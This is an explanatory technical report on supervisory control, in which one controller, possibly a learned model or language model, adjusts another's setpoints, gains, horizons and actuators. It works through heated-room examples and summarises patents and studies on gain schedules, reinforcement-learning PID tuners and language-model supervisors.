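# Using one AI controller to tune another: how it works, how it fails and how it can be audited

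## Controllers, settings and supervisors

A controller is a device or program that acts on a system to keep some measured quantity where someone wants it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, an autopilot for the heading of an aircraft, and the software in an insulin pump for a patient's blood glucose. Every controller has settings, such as its target value or how strongly it responds when the measurement is off target. Engineers often choose these settings by hand, but in many systems a second controller, called the supervisor, changes them while the first controller, called the subordinate, is running. Only the subordinate acts directly on the aircraft or the patient. Engineers were building such pairs for aircraft in the 1950s. Now either controller can be a machine-learning system, and the supervisor can even be a language model.

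### The feedback loop

A room with an electric heater has all the parts of a control system. The room is the plant, the engineers' term for whatever is being controlled. A thermometer measures its temperature, y. The resident wants 20 °C, which is the setpoint, r. The error is the difference e = r − y. In this feedback loop, the controller uses the error to set the heater's power, the power changes the temperature, the thermometer measures the change, and the controller computes a new error.

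The crudest rule switches the heater fully on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, which makes the temperature swing up and down. A gentler rule makes the power proportional to the error, u = K·e, where K is the gain, here in watts per degree. Suppose the setpoint is 20 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. With a gain of 400, the room settles at 16 °C, where the heater's 1,600 watts match the loss. With a gain of 1,900, it settles at 19 °C. A higher gain brings the room closer to the setpoint, but the heater and the thermometer both respond late, so at a high enough gain the controller overreacts to out-of-date readings and the temperature starts to oscillate. Any gain is therefore a compromise, and the best choice changes when the plant changes, for instance when someone leaves a window open.

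A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) closes the remaining gap by using more than the present error:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term reacts to the current error, the second to the sum of errors over time, and the third to the error's rate of change. In the heater, the second term keeps growing while the room is below 20 °C, so the power rises gradually until the error is gone. The third reduces the power when the temperature is climbing fast. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström recall a prediction from a 1989 conference that model-based methods would soon replace controllers of this family, which rely on what has already happened. They contrast it with a 2002 survey in which Desborough and Miller of Honeywell covered more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, and found that 98% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

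Model predictive control (MPC), the method that was supposed to replace it, plans ahead using a model of the plant that predicts the next state from the present state and action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a cycle in which the controller works out the best sequence of actions over the next N steps, applies only the first, measures again and replans. The controller plans this way because finding the best rule for an unlimited future is usually intractable, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, whereas a short plan that the controller keeps renewing can come very close to it if the engineer has tuned the horizon and the cost function well. An MPC heater with a weather forecast would start warming the room before a cold night. Its settings include the horizon N, the power limits, the model, and the weights that set how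 much a degree of discomfort counts against a kilowatt-hour.

Some controllers have no hand-written rule. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program finds the rule by trial and error. This rule is called a policy, and it maps what the controller observes to what it does. It is often written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The program searches for the policy with the highest expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is now a numerical reward rather than the setpoint, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the heater, the reward might be minus the discomfort minus the electricity bill. The finished policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and no single weight has a plain meaning the way Kp does.

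### The second loop

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, use a notation that fits any pair of supervisor and subordinate. The subordinate controller applies

u = κ(x; θ)

where x is what it measures and remembers, κ is its rule, and θ is the list of its settings. For a heater with the first two PID terms, x holds the temperature and the accumulated error, and θ = (r, Kp, Ki). The supervisor is a second rule, Λ, which runs at separate moments t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

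θ(tₖ) = Λ(observations up to tₖ, context)

The supervisor's last choice stays in force between tₖ and the next change, so θ changes only occasionally while x changes all the time. Du and Chan say θ can include references, constraints, gains, thresholds and operating modes. They intend Λ to be a language model, but a table of gains would also fit the formula.

The supervisor affects the plant only through κ. Suppose the proportional heater from before is running at 19 °C with a gain of 1,900. If a supervisor cuts the gain to 400, the power falls at once from 1,900 watts to 400. If the room were at exactly 20 °C, on a day warm enough to need no heating, the same cut would change nothing until the temperature moved. A bad setting can therefore have no visible effect for a long time.

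The outer loop can also be seen as a feedback loop that controls the performance of the inner one, a view that *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) sets out in detail. An engineer picks a measure of performance such as damping, which describes how quickly oscillations die away. The outer loop compares the measured damping with the desired damping and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. *Adaptive Control* adds that in practice a third level often decides whether conditions are suitable for the adjustment to run at all.

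The same textbook reports a simulation of the extra loop's effect. The plant was a vibrating system whose natural frequency dropped from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. A fixed controller designed for the original plant performed badly after the drop. A robust fixed controller, meaning one designed to tolerate a range of plants, was slightly slower before the drop but stayed acceptable afterwards. Adding adaptation to the ordinary controller restored the original performance after a delay, but a small, fast oscillation remained because the adaptation was fitting a model simpler than the actual plant. The oscillation did not appear when adaptation was added to the robust controller. Landau and colleagues conclude that the fixed controller should be made robust before anything is added above it. This advice seems sound, although the simulation covers only one plant and neither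 loop was learned.

They also state an assumption that is easy to forget, which is that for every state the plant may get into, some value of θ gives acceptable control. The supervisor only searches among settings, so if the problem lies elsewhere, the search won't help and may do harm. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, a textbook chapter on PID controllers, gives the example of a loop that oscillates because of friction in a valve. Practically every tuning device responds by lowering the gain, but that only makes the oscillation slower, and the valve still needs repair.

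### Four arrangements that look alike

The simplest system related to a supervisor is a tuner that runs once, before the controller is put into use. It disturbs the plant, evaluates the response and calculates θ, which then stays fixed. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* describes the relay method, in which the operator presses a button and the tuner replaces the PID controller with a relay, a switch that pushes the plant by a fixed amount in one direction or the other. This makes the plant oscillate. The tuner computes the gains from the period and size of the oscillation, then switches the PID controller back in, leaving no second loop. A language model that writes controller code also belongs in this category if engineers verify the code and freeze it before it runs on the plant.

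A self-adapting controller, by contrast, keeps changing θ for as long as it runs, using an update rule that is part of its own design. On a diagram it has two loops, just like a supervised controller, so the difference is partly whether the loops are treated as one controller or two. The difference still matters to whoever is accountable for the system, because two separate controllers can have different goals, information and owners, which is generally not true of the loops within a self-adapting controller.

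A supervisor in the strict sense changes another controller's settings during operation. The most common form is gain scheduling, where the supervisor is a look-up table from operating conditions to gains. Landau and colleagues mention commercial jet autopilots, whose settings change with speed and altitude, and a line for coating steel with zinc, where the controller's settings depend on the speed of the steel strip and the position of the actuator. Unlike more elaborate supervisors, a plain table doesn't measure whether the new gains helped. If the relation between the operating conditions and the plant's behavior changes, the table keeps supplying gains chosen for the old relation.

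A manager gives tasks to a lower controller but doesn't change its settings. *Hierarchical Control*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot whose top layer keeps a list of places to visit. The top layer passes the coordinates of the next place to the layer below, along with a limit of 200 steps. The lower layer steers towards the place and turns left whenever its whisker touches an obstacle, and the top layer never changes how it steers. Software agents that operate a computer can be arranged the same way. In *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025), the upper controller picks a type of action, such as mouse control or a key combination, and the lower one carries out the clicks and key presses.

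A manager can be hard to tell from a supervisor, because a pair of target coordinates looks a lot like a setpoint. A usable test is whether the instruction has an end. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes an upper policy that picks a new task only when the previous one terminates. A setting, by contrast, stays in force until somebody or something changes it. Real systems can use both kinds of instruction, and a robot's upper layer may send a destination and a speed limit in the same message.

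*Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* recommends fixed settings, which a one-off tuner can find, when the demands are modest or the plant does not change. If the plant changes in ways that can be predicted from a measurement, it recommends gain scheduling, which is simpler and more robust than continuous adaptation. It reserves continuous adaptation for changes that no available measurement can be used to predict, such as wear, fouling or variation in raw materials.

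### When one of the two is AI

In this report, a controller counts as AI if its rule was learned from data or experience, or if it is a language model. An ordinary PID controller, a table of gains and an MPC with a hand-built model are all conventional. When one controller tunes another, the AI can be the tuner, the controller being tuned, or both. Most of the theory comes from a fourth case, in which both are conventional.

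Du and Chan favour using a language model as a supervisor over a conventional controller, because a fast inner loop with known guarantees keeps the plant steady. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) uses this design. Its language model reads a written description of the situation and returns a structured decision. A fixed mapping then turns each part of the decision into a threshold, a cost weight or a resource priority for a lower-level feedback controller, MPC or optimisation program. The lower level does the calculations and enforces the physical limits that its model contains.

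The reverse case puts a conventional supervisor over a learned controller. *Combined Learned and Dynamic Control System* (Hoffmann, Teichner and Vear, 2024), a University of Chicago patent, describes a subordinate controller that combines a conventional filter with a learned model of the plant. Such a controller may do poorly when conditions drift away from its training data, so an over-controller monitors the plant's output and can change the subordinate's setpoint, feedback gain or learning rate, or swap its learned model for another type. In an electric car, one over-controller might govern two subordinates, one for the battery and one for the motor. The patent also allows the over-controller to have a learned part of its own, which gives the third case, where both controllers are learned. As evidence that these arrangements work, a patent is weaker than a test.

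### From gain schedules to language models

The idea came out of aviation. Fast aircraft of the 1950s flew across such a range of speeds and heights that no single set of gains suited all of them. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering use of the word "adaptation" to Drenick and Shahbender, who borrowed it from biology in 1957. A year later Whitaker and colleagues at MIT published what became known as the MIT rule:

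dθ/dt = −k·e·(∂e/∂θ)

Here e is the difference between the aircraft's actual response and the response specified by a reference model. The rule moves each setting in the direction that reduces e², at a speed set by k. This is gradient descent, which is also now used to train neural networks, running as an outer loop around an ordinary flight controller.

It could also go unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, calls those years the brave era, in which people had an idea, built it, simulated it and flew it, with little analysis and some disasters, including the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967. Researchers developed a theory of stability in the following decade, then had to extend it in the 1980s because even the stable rules could fail under disturbances or when the plant had dynamics that the model left out. According to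 *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, gain scheduling eventually solved the original flight problem. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, suggest that part of the method's appeal is that it splits one hard nonlinear problem into many linear ones, and safety certification often rests on linear methods.

Machine learning developed two-level control separately from adaptive control. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) traces it from feudal reinforcement learning in 1992, through "options" in 1999, which are learned skills that each run until they finish, to language models that put skills in sequence from about 2022. In the terms used above, these are mostly managers. The two fields have long been in contact, and Sutton and colleagues argued in 1992 that reinforcement learning is a form of adaptive control. Language models that adjust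 θ now combine the two approaches. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem for such systems. Adaptive control had much the same problem when test flights of MIT's system began in the summer of 1961.

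## Which settings a supervisor can change

The University of Chicago patent on combined learned and dynamic control covers an unusually wide range of settings that a supervisor can change. Hoffmann and colleagues first patented the design in September 2022, and a second patent with different claims followed in October 2024. The subordinate is a hybrid controller with three parts. The constraint holds the target value. The dynamic part, for example a filter or an integrator, determines how strongly and how quickly to correct the gap between the target and the measurement. The learned model turns that correction into commands for the actuators, the devices that act on the plant. In one of the patent's examples, the plant is a computer with four processing units, and the learned model is a look-up table. Each row gives the clock speeds of all four units, the number of active cores in two of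 them and the bit width of the calculations in the other two.

The supervisor, which the patent calls a governing controller, can alter any of these parts. It can also change which actuators the subordinate controls.

### Setpoints and constraints

A setpoint is a target, while a constraint is a boundary that the plant should not cross. Changing either one doesn't change how the subordinate reacts. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of a merchant that promises two-day delivery. When bad weather affects the roads, the supervisor changes the target to four days, and the warehouse and truck controllers reallocate their resources accordingly.

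If the setpoint is wrong, the subordinate holds the plant at the wrong value, and the inner loop shows no sign of a problem because its error is close to zero. A constraint that is too tight may leave the subordinate with no acceptable action, and one that is too loose lets the plant enter states that damage it. *Understanding and Auto-Adjusting Performance-Related Configurations* (2017), a study of software patches and forum questions, found that about half of the settings that affect a program's performance can push it past a hard limit, such as the available memory. More than half take effect only when a particular event occurs, so a bad value can go unnoticed until then.

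### Gains and filter poles

Changing a gain moves the loop's pole, which describes how quickly a disturbance dies away. In a controller that works in steps, the pole can be a single number p, and each step multiplies the plant's deviation from its resting value by p. A pole of 0 removes the deviation in one step, while a pole of 0.75 leaves three quarters of it after each step. If p is negative, the plant swings from one side of its resting value to the other, and if p is below −1, each swing is larger than the last.

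The heated room from the previous section shows how the gain and the pole are related. Suppose that the controller sets the power every five minutes. In that time the room loses 5% of its temperature difference from the outside air, which is at 0 °C, and gains 0.0005 degrees for every watt of heating:

T(next) = 0.95·T + 0.0005·u, where u = K·(r − T)

Putting the second formula into the first gives

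T(next) = (0.95 − 0.0005·K)·T + 0.0005·K·r

The pole is the number that multiplies T, so p = 0.95 − 0.0005·K. The pole is 0.75 at a gain of 400, 0 at a gain of 1,900, and −1 at a gain of 3,900.

In the next example, a heat pump that can also cool replaces the heater. The room is at 19 °C with a setpoint of 20 °C and a gain of 1,900, and the supervisor raises the gain to 4,300 to remove the remaining 1 °C error. The new resting temperature is closer to the setpoint, at about 19.5 °C, but the pole is now −1.2. The next five readings are 20.2, 18.8, 20.5, 18.4 and 20.9 °C, and the swings keep growing until the heat pump reaches its limits.

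Suppose the supervisor had left the gain at 1,900 and raised the setpoint from 20 to 22 °C. The room would have reached 20.9 °C at the next reading and stayed there. The setpoint does not appear in the formula for the pole, so changing it cannot make this loop unstable. With a pole of 0, the next temperature is always 0.95 times the setpoint. If the supervisor may only choose setpoints from 16 to 24 °C, the temperature stays between 15.2 and 22.8 °C after the first step, however often the supervisor changes the setpoint. A loop that overshoots needs wider margins, but as long as it is linear and stable, its largest excursion is still proportional to the permitted range.

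A safe range for the gain is harder to find because it depends on the plant. In a room with half the heat capacity, the temperature changes about twice as fast, and the formula becomes T(next) = 0.90·T + 0.001·u. A gain of 1,900, which was ideal in the first room, now puts the pole at −1. An engineer who limits the setpoint needs to know that the loop is stable and which temperatures are acceptable, but limiting the gain also requires knowing how strongly the room responds, which may change.

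Du and Chan give a general version of this reasoning for language-model supervisors. If the subordinate's output never changes by more than L times the change in its settings, a bounded mistake in the settings causes a bounded mistake in the output. For the heat pump's setpoint, L is the gain, 1,900 watts per degree. For the gain, L is the size of the error r − T, and a bad enough gain makes that error grow, so there is no fixed L for the gain unless something else already keeps the error small. Du and Chan also assume that the loop withstands disturbances when its settings are ideal, and they offer the argument as a design template rather than a theorem.

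Mishra's thesis describes CALOREE, a controller that assigns processor cores and clock speeds so that programs meet their deadlines while using little energy. A learned model predicts how much each configuration speeds up a program, and a formula sets the pole according to the model's uncertainty. If the predictions may be wrong by a factor of Δ, the pole must be at least 1 − 2/Δ. The same rule applies to the heated room. The smaller room responds twice as strongly as expected, so Δ is 2 and a pole of 0 is the lowest the rule allows. A pole of 0.75 would tolerate a factor of 8.

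Mishra ran 20 programs on small computer boards with phone-type processors. With the pole fixed at 0, CALOREE missed 45% of deadlines. With the same kind of learned model but a pole that adapted to the uncertainty, it missed 5.5% and used 4.4% more energy than the best possible allocation. Only the treatment of the pole differed, so the comparison is a fair test of this setting. It does not test a separate supervisor, because the formula that adapts the pole is part of CALOREE.

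### Horizon, weights and replanning times

An MPC has settings that a PID controller lacks, including its planning horizon, how often it replans, and the weights in its objective. If the horizon is too short, the MPC misses consequences that come just after the plan ends. A longer horizon takes more computing and relies on predictions further ahead, where an imperfect model is usually less accurate. If the MPC replans too rarely, the plant follows an outdated plan. Bad weights are harder to spot because the MPC can optimize correctly and still produce a bad result, such as keeping a room cold because the heating bill counts for too much against discomfort.

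*Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (Bøhn, Gros and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned supervisor for a conventional model predictive controller (MPC). The test system was a simulated pendulum on a cart, and the MPC was deliberately given a model in which the pendulum was twice as heavy as the simulated one. One neural network chose a planning horizon of 1 to 40 steps, and another decided at each 0.04-second step whether to replan. Between plans, a simpler feedback controller corrected deviations, and training also tuned its weights. The MPC's own weights stayed fixed because tuning them would have added a lot of computation.

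The trained supervisor improved control performance by 18.4% and cut total computing time by 36% compared with the best fixed settings, which were a horizon of 31 steps and a new plan at every step. The researchers then altered the best trained supervisor one thing at a time. Capping the horizon at 31 steps raised the total cost, which counts both control and computation, by 13.41%. Restoring the simpler controller's original weights raised it by only 1.95%. Replanning every four steps, the supervisor's own average rate, raised it by 35.45%. Since this fixed schedule used the same amount of computation, the benefit came largely from choosing when to replan.

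The best value of one setting also depended on the others. A supervisor that controlled only the horizon chose an average of 28 to 31 steps, but the one that controlled all the settings always chose 40. An engineer who had tested the horizon alone might well have capped it at 31. Limiting settings to a permitted range also doesn't guarantee safety. Bøhn and colleagues state that their method has no mechanism to ensure stability. One variant, which began training by replanning only 10% of the time, sometimes ran the cart past the limit of its track.

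### The settings of a learned part

The learning rate sets how far each new observation moves a learned model. A rate that is too high makes the model follow noise, so the controller's behaviour keeps shifting, while one that is too low leaves the model describing the plant as it used to be. The supervisor can also control when the model learns. In the patent, updates may follow a schedule or an event such as a sudden drop in performance, and the supervisor can trigger one at any time.

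Hoffmann and colleagues suggest updating the model more often, and in larger steps, when its predictions are inaccurate. That makes sense if the plant has changed. But a faulty sensor also makes the predictions look inaccurate, and faster learning then only makes the model fit the faulty readings sooner.

The supervisor may also replace the model with one of another type. The patent's example is a switch from regularised regression, which gives a single estimate, to a Bayesian model, which also estimates its uncertainty. The choice of model clearly mattered in Mishra's experiments. The 5.5% figure came from a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines a few observations of the current program with data from earlier programs that behaved similarly. With the other learning methods, CALOREE did about as well as an older adaptive controller, which missed 14% of deadlines. Switching models during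 operation can be risky because the new model may turn the same push into a very different command.

### The set of actuators

In the patent, the supervisor can also give the subordinate a new actuator, for instance when a computing resource becomes adjustable after installation. The supervisor can also remove actuators, which is one way to keep the subordinate within safe bounds.

Adding an actuator can have the same effect as raising the gain. Suppose the supervisor connects a second, identical heat pump to the first room and both follow the same command. The room now gets two watts for every watt the controller commands, so with a gain of 1,900 the pole falls from 0 to −0.95. The loop is still stable, but oscillations take more than an hour to shrink by half. A learned model also has no data on a new actuator. Removing an actuator may leave the subordinate unable to reach its setpoint.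 If the subordinate is a PID controller, its accumulated error then keeps growing, and the plant can overshoot badly when the actuator returns.

### How the patent matches remedies to misbehaviour

The supervisor in the patent works from the same kind of error signal as an ordinary controller:

e(t) = c(t) − b(t)

Here c is the constraint or goal and b is the measured behaviour. The system measures the plant's output and computes a performance figure from it, and the subordinate acts on the difference between that figure and the goal. The system then measures the output again. The supervisor looks for a pattern in both figures and issues a new setting, which the subordinate uses the next time it acts.

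| Pattern | What e(t) does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Keeps changing sign | Slow the controller down at once, and correct the learned model more gradually |
| Slow recovery | Jumps, then takes many steps to return to near zero | Make the controller more responsive |
| Steady under- or over-performance | Settles at a large positive or negative value | Change the learner, the controller or the goal; replace a goal that the plant can no longer reach |
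| Favouring one side of a constraint | Has the same sign most of the time | Add the new data to the learned model, and adjust the controller |

Changing the learned model is one remedy for oscillation, because the model may contain a false optimum, a configuration that looks better than its neighbours but is not the best overall. The supervisor can add that configuration and its actual result to the training data to remove the false optimum from the next version of the model. If the model already learns continuously, the supervisor can raise its learning rate instead.

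The patent gives inconsistent advice on how to adjust the controller when a system oscillates. One passage recommends faster convergence, and a later one recommends slowing the controller down. The heated-room example supports the later advice, since cutting the gain from 4,300 to 400 moves the pole from −1.2 to 0.75 and stops the oscillation.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the supervisor does not need to know what caused the misbehaviour. This makes the design widely applicable, but it is also a weakness because different faults can produce the same pattern. An oscillation caused by valve friction, as in the previous section, looks the same as one caused by excessive gain. The patent also does not specify thresholds, so a designer must decide how large a bias or how slow a recovery counts as misbehaviour.

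Although a patent shows a design rather than measured performance, this one lists results, including 14% less energy use on a phone processor than with other advanced methods and 60% fewer crashes in a data-storage service. It doesn't give the number of trials or how much the results varied. It also doesn't compare the same subordinate with and without a supervisor, which would show whether the second loop helps.

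### The virtual goal

When the supervisor should change neither the learner nor the controller, it can replace the specified goal with one of its own, which Hoffmann and colleagues call a virtual goal. This can compensate for unexpected noise. Suppose a web service must answer 95% of requests within 100 milliseconds. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, an average of 83 milliseconds is fast enough. If the standard deviation turns out to be 20, the average has to fall to about 67. The supervisor can give the subordinate this stricter target so that the user still gets the service originally specified.

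The other use is for goals that the plant can no longer meet, for example because a server has failed. Engineers normally test during design whether a controller can reach its goal. In the patent, the supervisor repeats this test during operation. If the controller can't reach the goal, the supervisor sets a different one and reports the problem. The report is essential because a supervisor that can relax goals can also hide failures. Under a looser goal, e(t) can be zero while the user's actual requirement goes unmet.

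### What the interface should fix in advance

For each setting, the interface between the two controllers should fix a permitted range, a maximum step, a minimum interval between changes and a default value. Building engineers already use this kind of interface in trim and respond, a method from a guideline by ASHRAE, the American society for heating and air-conditioning engineers. The method adjusts setpoints such as the air pressure that a fan maintains, and rooms that need more air send requests. In the ASHRAE (2019) version, the supervisor moves the setpoint by a small fixed amount, the trim, at every time step T. If the number of requests R exceeds I, the number it may ignore, the supervisor also makes a response of SPres·(R − I), up to a maximum of SPres-max. The setpoint must stay between SPmin and SPmax, and it returns to a default, SP0, when the fan is off.

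In an invented example, the setpoint can range from 50 to 400 pascals and changes every two minutes. The trim is −10 pascals, and the response is 15 pascals per request above the first two, up to a maximum of 40. Eight requests would call for a response of 90 pascals, but the limit cuts this to 40, and after the trim the setpoint rises by 30. If a fault produced 800 requests, the setpoint would still rise by only 30 pascals per step, so it would take 20 minutes to climb from 100 pascals to the maximum, which gives an operator time to notice.

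A gain's range must come from a stability analysis, with a margin for changes in the plant. *CoPPer* (Imes, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) includes an explicit gain limit in a controller that caps a processor's power to meet speed targets, where each further increase in power adds less speed than the last. The range can also be built into the supervisor. Bøhn and colleagues scaled and clipped their neural network's output so that it could not set a horizon outside 1 to 40.

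The maximum step size matters even for a setpoint, because the subordinate controller reacts to a change at once. With a gain of 1,900 watts per degree, raising the setpoint by two degrees immediately adds 3,800 watts, while a limit of half a degree per change would keep the jump to 950 watts. The minimum interval between changes should be long enough for the effect of one change to show before the next, so it depends on how fast the inner loop settles. If the supervisor is a language model, the interval also can't be shorter than the time the model needs to produce each answer.

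Defaults need as much care as limits. *Understanding and Auto-Adjusting Performance-Related Configurations* reports that almost half of the patches to performance settings fixed problems caused by bad defaults. ASHRAE (2024) replaced its guideline's fixed default for the number of ignored requests with instructions for choosing the number for each application, because the default did not suit many of them. The documentation of a trim-and-respond block from OpenModelica, a simulation platform, also requires designers to tune the trim, the response and the time step for stable control.

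The interface also has to define what happens when the supervisor fails. In the scheme Du and Chan describe, the last setting stays in force if a call to the language model times out. That works for a short interruption, but after a long one the old setting may no longer suit the plant. It would then be safer for the setting to expire and the controller to return to a tested default.

Limiting each setting separately is not enough when settings interact. In the heated room, a gain of 1,900 is fine with one heat pump, and a gain of 900 is fine with two. But a supervisor that chose a gain of 1,900 with two heat pumps would bring the loop close to instability without breaking either limit. The interface could prevent this by limiting the gain multiplied by the number of heat pumps.

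## How a supervisor turns its inputs into new settings

A supervisor needs a rule for choosing values within the limits set by the interface. An engineer can store the choices in a table, or a program can learn the rule by trial and error. A language model can choose values based on a written description of the situation. If the subordinate is also learning, its behavior is already changing while the supervisor tunes it.

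### A table of gains

In a gain schedule, the supervisor uses a table of gains stored for different operating conditions. It finds the conditions on either side of the measured one and interpolates between their gains. An engineer fills the table beforehand by modelling the plant under a few conditions and tuning a controller for each, so the supervisor needs no training signal.

Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2022), in *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning*, built a schedule small enough to check by hand. Their simulated plant reacts to its controller after a delay of ten seconds, and its process gain g, which is how far the output finally moves per unit of input, can drift. They tuned one PID controller for g = 0.3, which gave Kp = 2.87, and another for g = 0.6, which gave Kp = 1.44. The other two settings were the same in both. Between these two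 points the schedule follows a straight line:

Kp = 2.87 − 1.43·(g − 0.3)/0.3

How strongly the whole loop reacts depends on the product g·Kp. This is about 0.86 at both stored points but 0.97 halfway between them, an eighth above the design value. Interpolating between two good controllers therefore introduces an error, which is small here but grows when the stored points are further apart.

Outside the table, the errors are worse. If the supervisor extends the line, Kp reaches zero at g = 0.9 and then turns negative, so the controller pushes the plant the wrong way. If the supervisor holds the last entry, the loop at g = 0.9 reacts one and a half times as strongly as intended. Holding the last entry is safer, but the table still needs to cover the plant's full range of operating conditions.

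### Reinforcement learning over a PID controller

A reinforcement-learning tuner treats the plant and its PID controller together as its environment. Its action is a new set of gains, and its reward is a score for how well the loop then performs. It needs no model of the plant, but it has to try gains to learn which are good, and some of those it tries may be dangerous.

Lakhani and colleagues deal with this danger by keeping a cautious PID controller in reserve. They first run this baseline controller for one episode, a test of 200 seconds in which the plant must reach a new setpoint, and record its total squared error. Each training episode then has four steps:

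1. A neural network called the actor receives samples of the previous episode's outputs, inputs and setpoint. It proposes three PID settings, and the program adds random noise and clips the result to a permitted range.
2. The loop runs with these settings while a monitor adds up the squared error. If the sum exceeds λ times the baseline's total, the monitor switches to the baseline settings for the rest of the episode. The experiments used λ = 1.
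3. The proposed settings receive minus the total squared error of the whole episode as their reward, including the part after the switch.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the long-run reward from the samples and settings. The program then adjusts the actor towards settings for which the critic predicts a higher reward.

When the tuner could adjust all three settings, it converged within 2,000 episodes with or without the monitor. Many episodes scored as low as −40 without the monitor, but none scored below −20 with it. Lakhani and colleagues report that every set of gains they implemented was stable. However, they count only the gains in force at the end of an episode, so an unstable controller could still run until its error reached the threshold. With λ = 1, a bad trial may accumulate as much error as a full baseline episode before the monitor stops it. That much error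 may be acceptable when controlling a water tank but could be far too much when treating a patient.

Another test compared the tuner with the schedule described above while the process gain rose from 0.3 to 0.5 over 1,000 episodes. The schedule performed steadily throughout, while the learned tuner got worse, then recovered and finished slightly ahead. However, the simulation gave the schedule the exact process gain at every moment, and a real plant may have no instrument that measures it. The learned tuner needed only the loop's own record, but it controlled the process poorly until it recovered.

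A physical experiment came a year earlier. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, tuned a PID controller that held the water level in a tank, without any training in simulation. Their design has no separate network that proposes gains. The PID controller is itself the policy, and its three gains, plus a term that handles limits on the pump, are the only weights that the policy has. A critic network learns Q, the future reward to expect if the controller requests flow u in a given situation. In simplified form, the rule for the integral gain is

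Ki ← Ki + α·average of (e·∂Q/∂u)

where α sets the size of the step. If the critic predicts that more flow would have been better when the level was too low, both factors are positive and the rule raises Ki. The other gains follow the same rule, each with its own term of the PID formula in place of e.

The reward was minus the absolute error, with a small penalty for sudden changes in flow. Two runs started from different gains. At first, the controller overshot by roughly 40% in one and took about three and a half minutes to settle in the other. Performance levelled off after around ten episodes of four minutes each, so tuning took about 40 minutes. Across three experiments, the accumulated absolute error averaged 18% less than with a standard tuning formula and 27% less than with a commercial automatic tuner. That comparison somewhat favours the learned tuner, because it was trained on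 almost the same measure, while the formula and the commercial tuner were designed for other aims. The commercial tuner was also faster, taking about ten minutes. If tracking became too poor, the software could return to gains known to be stable.

The newest of these studies, *Reinforcement learning based automatic tuning of PID controllers* (van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig, 2025), simulates a harder plant, a mill that grinds ore. Three controllers, each with a proportional and an integral setting, regulate the particle size, the slurry level in a sump and how full the mill is. The loops disturb one another. Pumping more slurry to correct the particle size, for example, also lowers the level in the sump. The tuner receives the new setpoints, chooses all six settings at once and waits two hours for the plant to settle. Its reward then subtracts weighted penalties for the squared errors and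 the movements of the actuators. The researchers gave movements of the sump's water valve a weight of 10,000 when the particle size changes, because aggressive use of that valve upsets the particle size.

They trained the tuner with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one batch of experience can change a policy. Let c be the new policy's probability of choosing a given action divided by the old policy's, and let A be how much better the action scored than expected. PPO maximises the average of

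min(c·A, clip(c, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

If an action did well, making it more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further benefit, so one lucky test can't change the policy completely.

Van Niekerk and colleagues restricted the choice of settings in advance instead of watching for trouble. They started with six settings from a standard formula and calculated that all six could vary together by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction before the worst combination made a linear model of the mill unstable. Training produced no unstable responses, although the calculation holds only near the operating point of that linear model. The limits may also have excluded better settings, since the proportional gain for the sump was about 85 after training on linear models, just below its ceiling of 86.3.

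On the full nonlinear model, the tuned controllers reduced the squared tracking error by 43.5% for particle size and 29.1% for mill filling, compared with the formula's settings. The tuner first trained in simulation on simple linear models, where its reward settled after about 4,000 episodes. It then needed about 300 more on the nonlinear model. Each of those 300 episodes would take four hours on a real mill, so together they would take at least 50 days. The researchers suggest training during production with setpoint changes too small to harm quality.

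These studies needed very different amounts of experience, and the plant's speed explains only part of the difference. Lawrence and colleagues trained their critic on individual moments within an episode and adjusted four controller weights. The other two tuners received a single score per episode and had to train a whole network to choose the settings. Lakhani and colleagues' 2,000 episodes would take more than four and a half days on a real plant as fast as their simulated one.

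The same approach works for an MPC. In the pendulum experiment by Bøhn and colleagues, the supervisor set the MPC's planning horizon and decided when to replan. That supervisor could act at every time step, so it had to learn which of many earlier choices had caused a good or bad result. A tuner that changes settings once per episode avoids this difficulty, but it can't respond to events during the episode.

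### A language model as supervisor

Traffic incidents, weather warnings and priorities are hard to put into a table of gains, but a language model can read them as text. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, from August 2026, tests a language model as the supervisor of conventional controllers in two simulations. One is a stretch of expressway in Changchun, China, with eight controlled on-ramps. The other is a virtual power plant, in which one operator manages solar panels, a battery, electric-vehicle chargers and air conditioning as a unit.

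Each ramp has a gate that closes when the road beside it becomes too crowded. The gate closes when measured occupancy reaches c + δ/2 and reopens when it falls to c − δ/2, where c is a fixed centre and δ is the width of the band around it. The language model can change this rule only by naming a role. "Sensitive" sets δ to 0.04, "Standard" to 0.10 and "Sluggish" to 0.20, while "Always-Open" switches the rule off. At a ramp with a centre of 28%, a Sensitive gate closes at 30% and reopens at 26%, while a Sluggish one closes at 38% and reopens at 18%.

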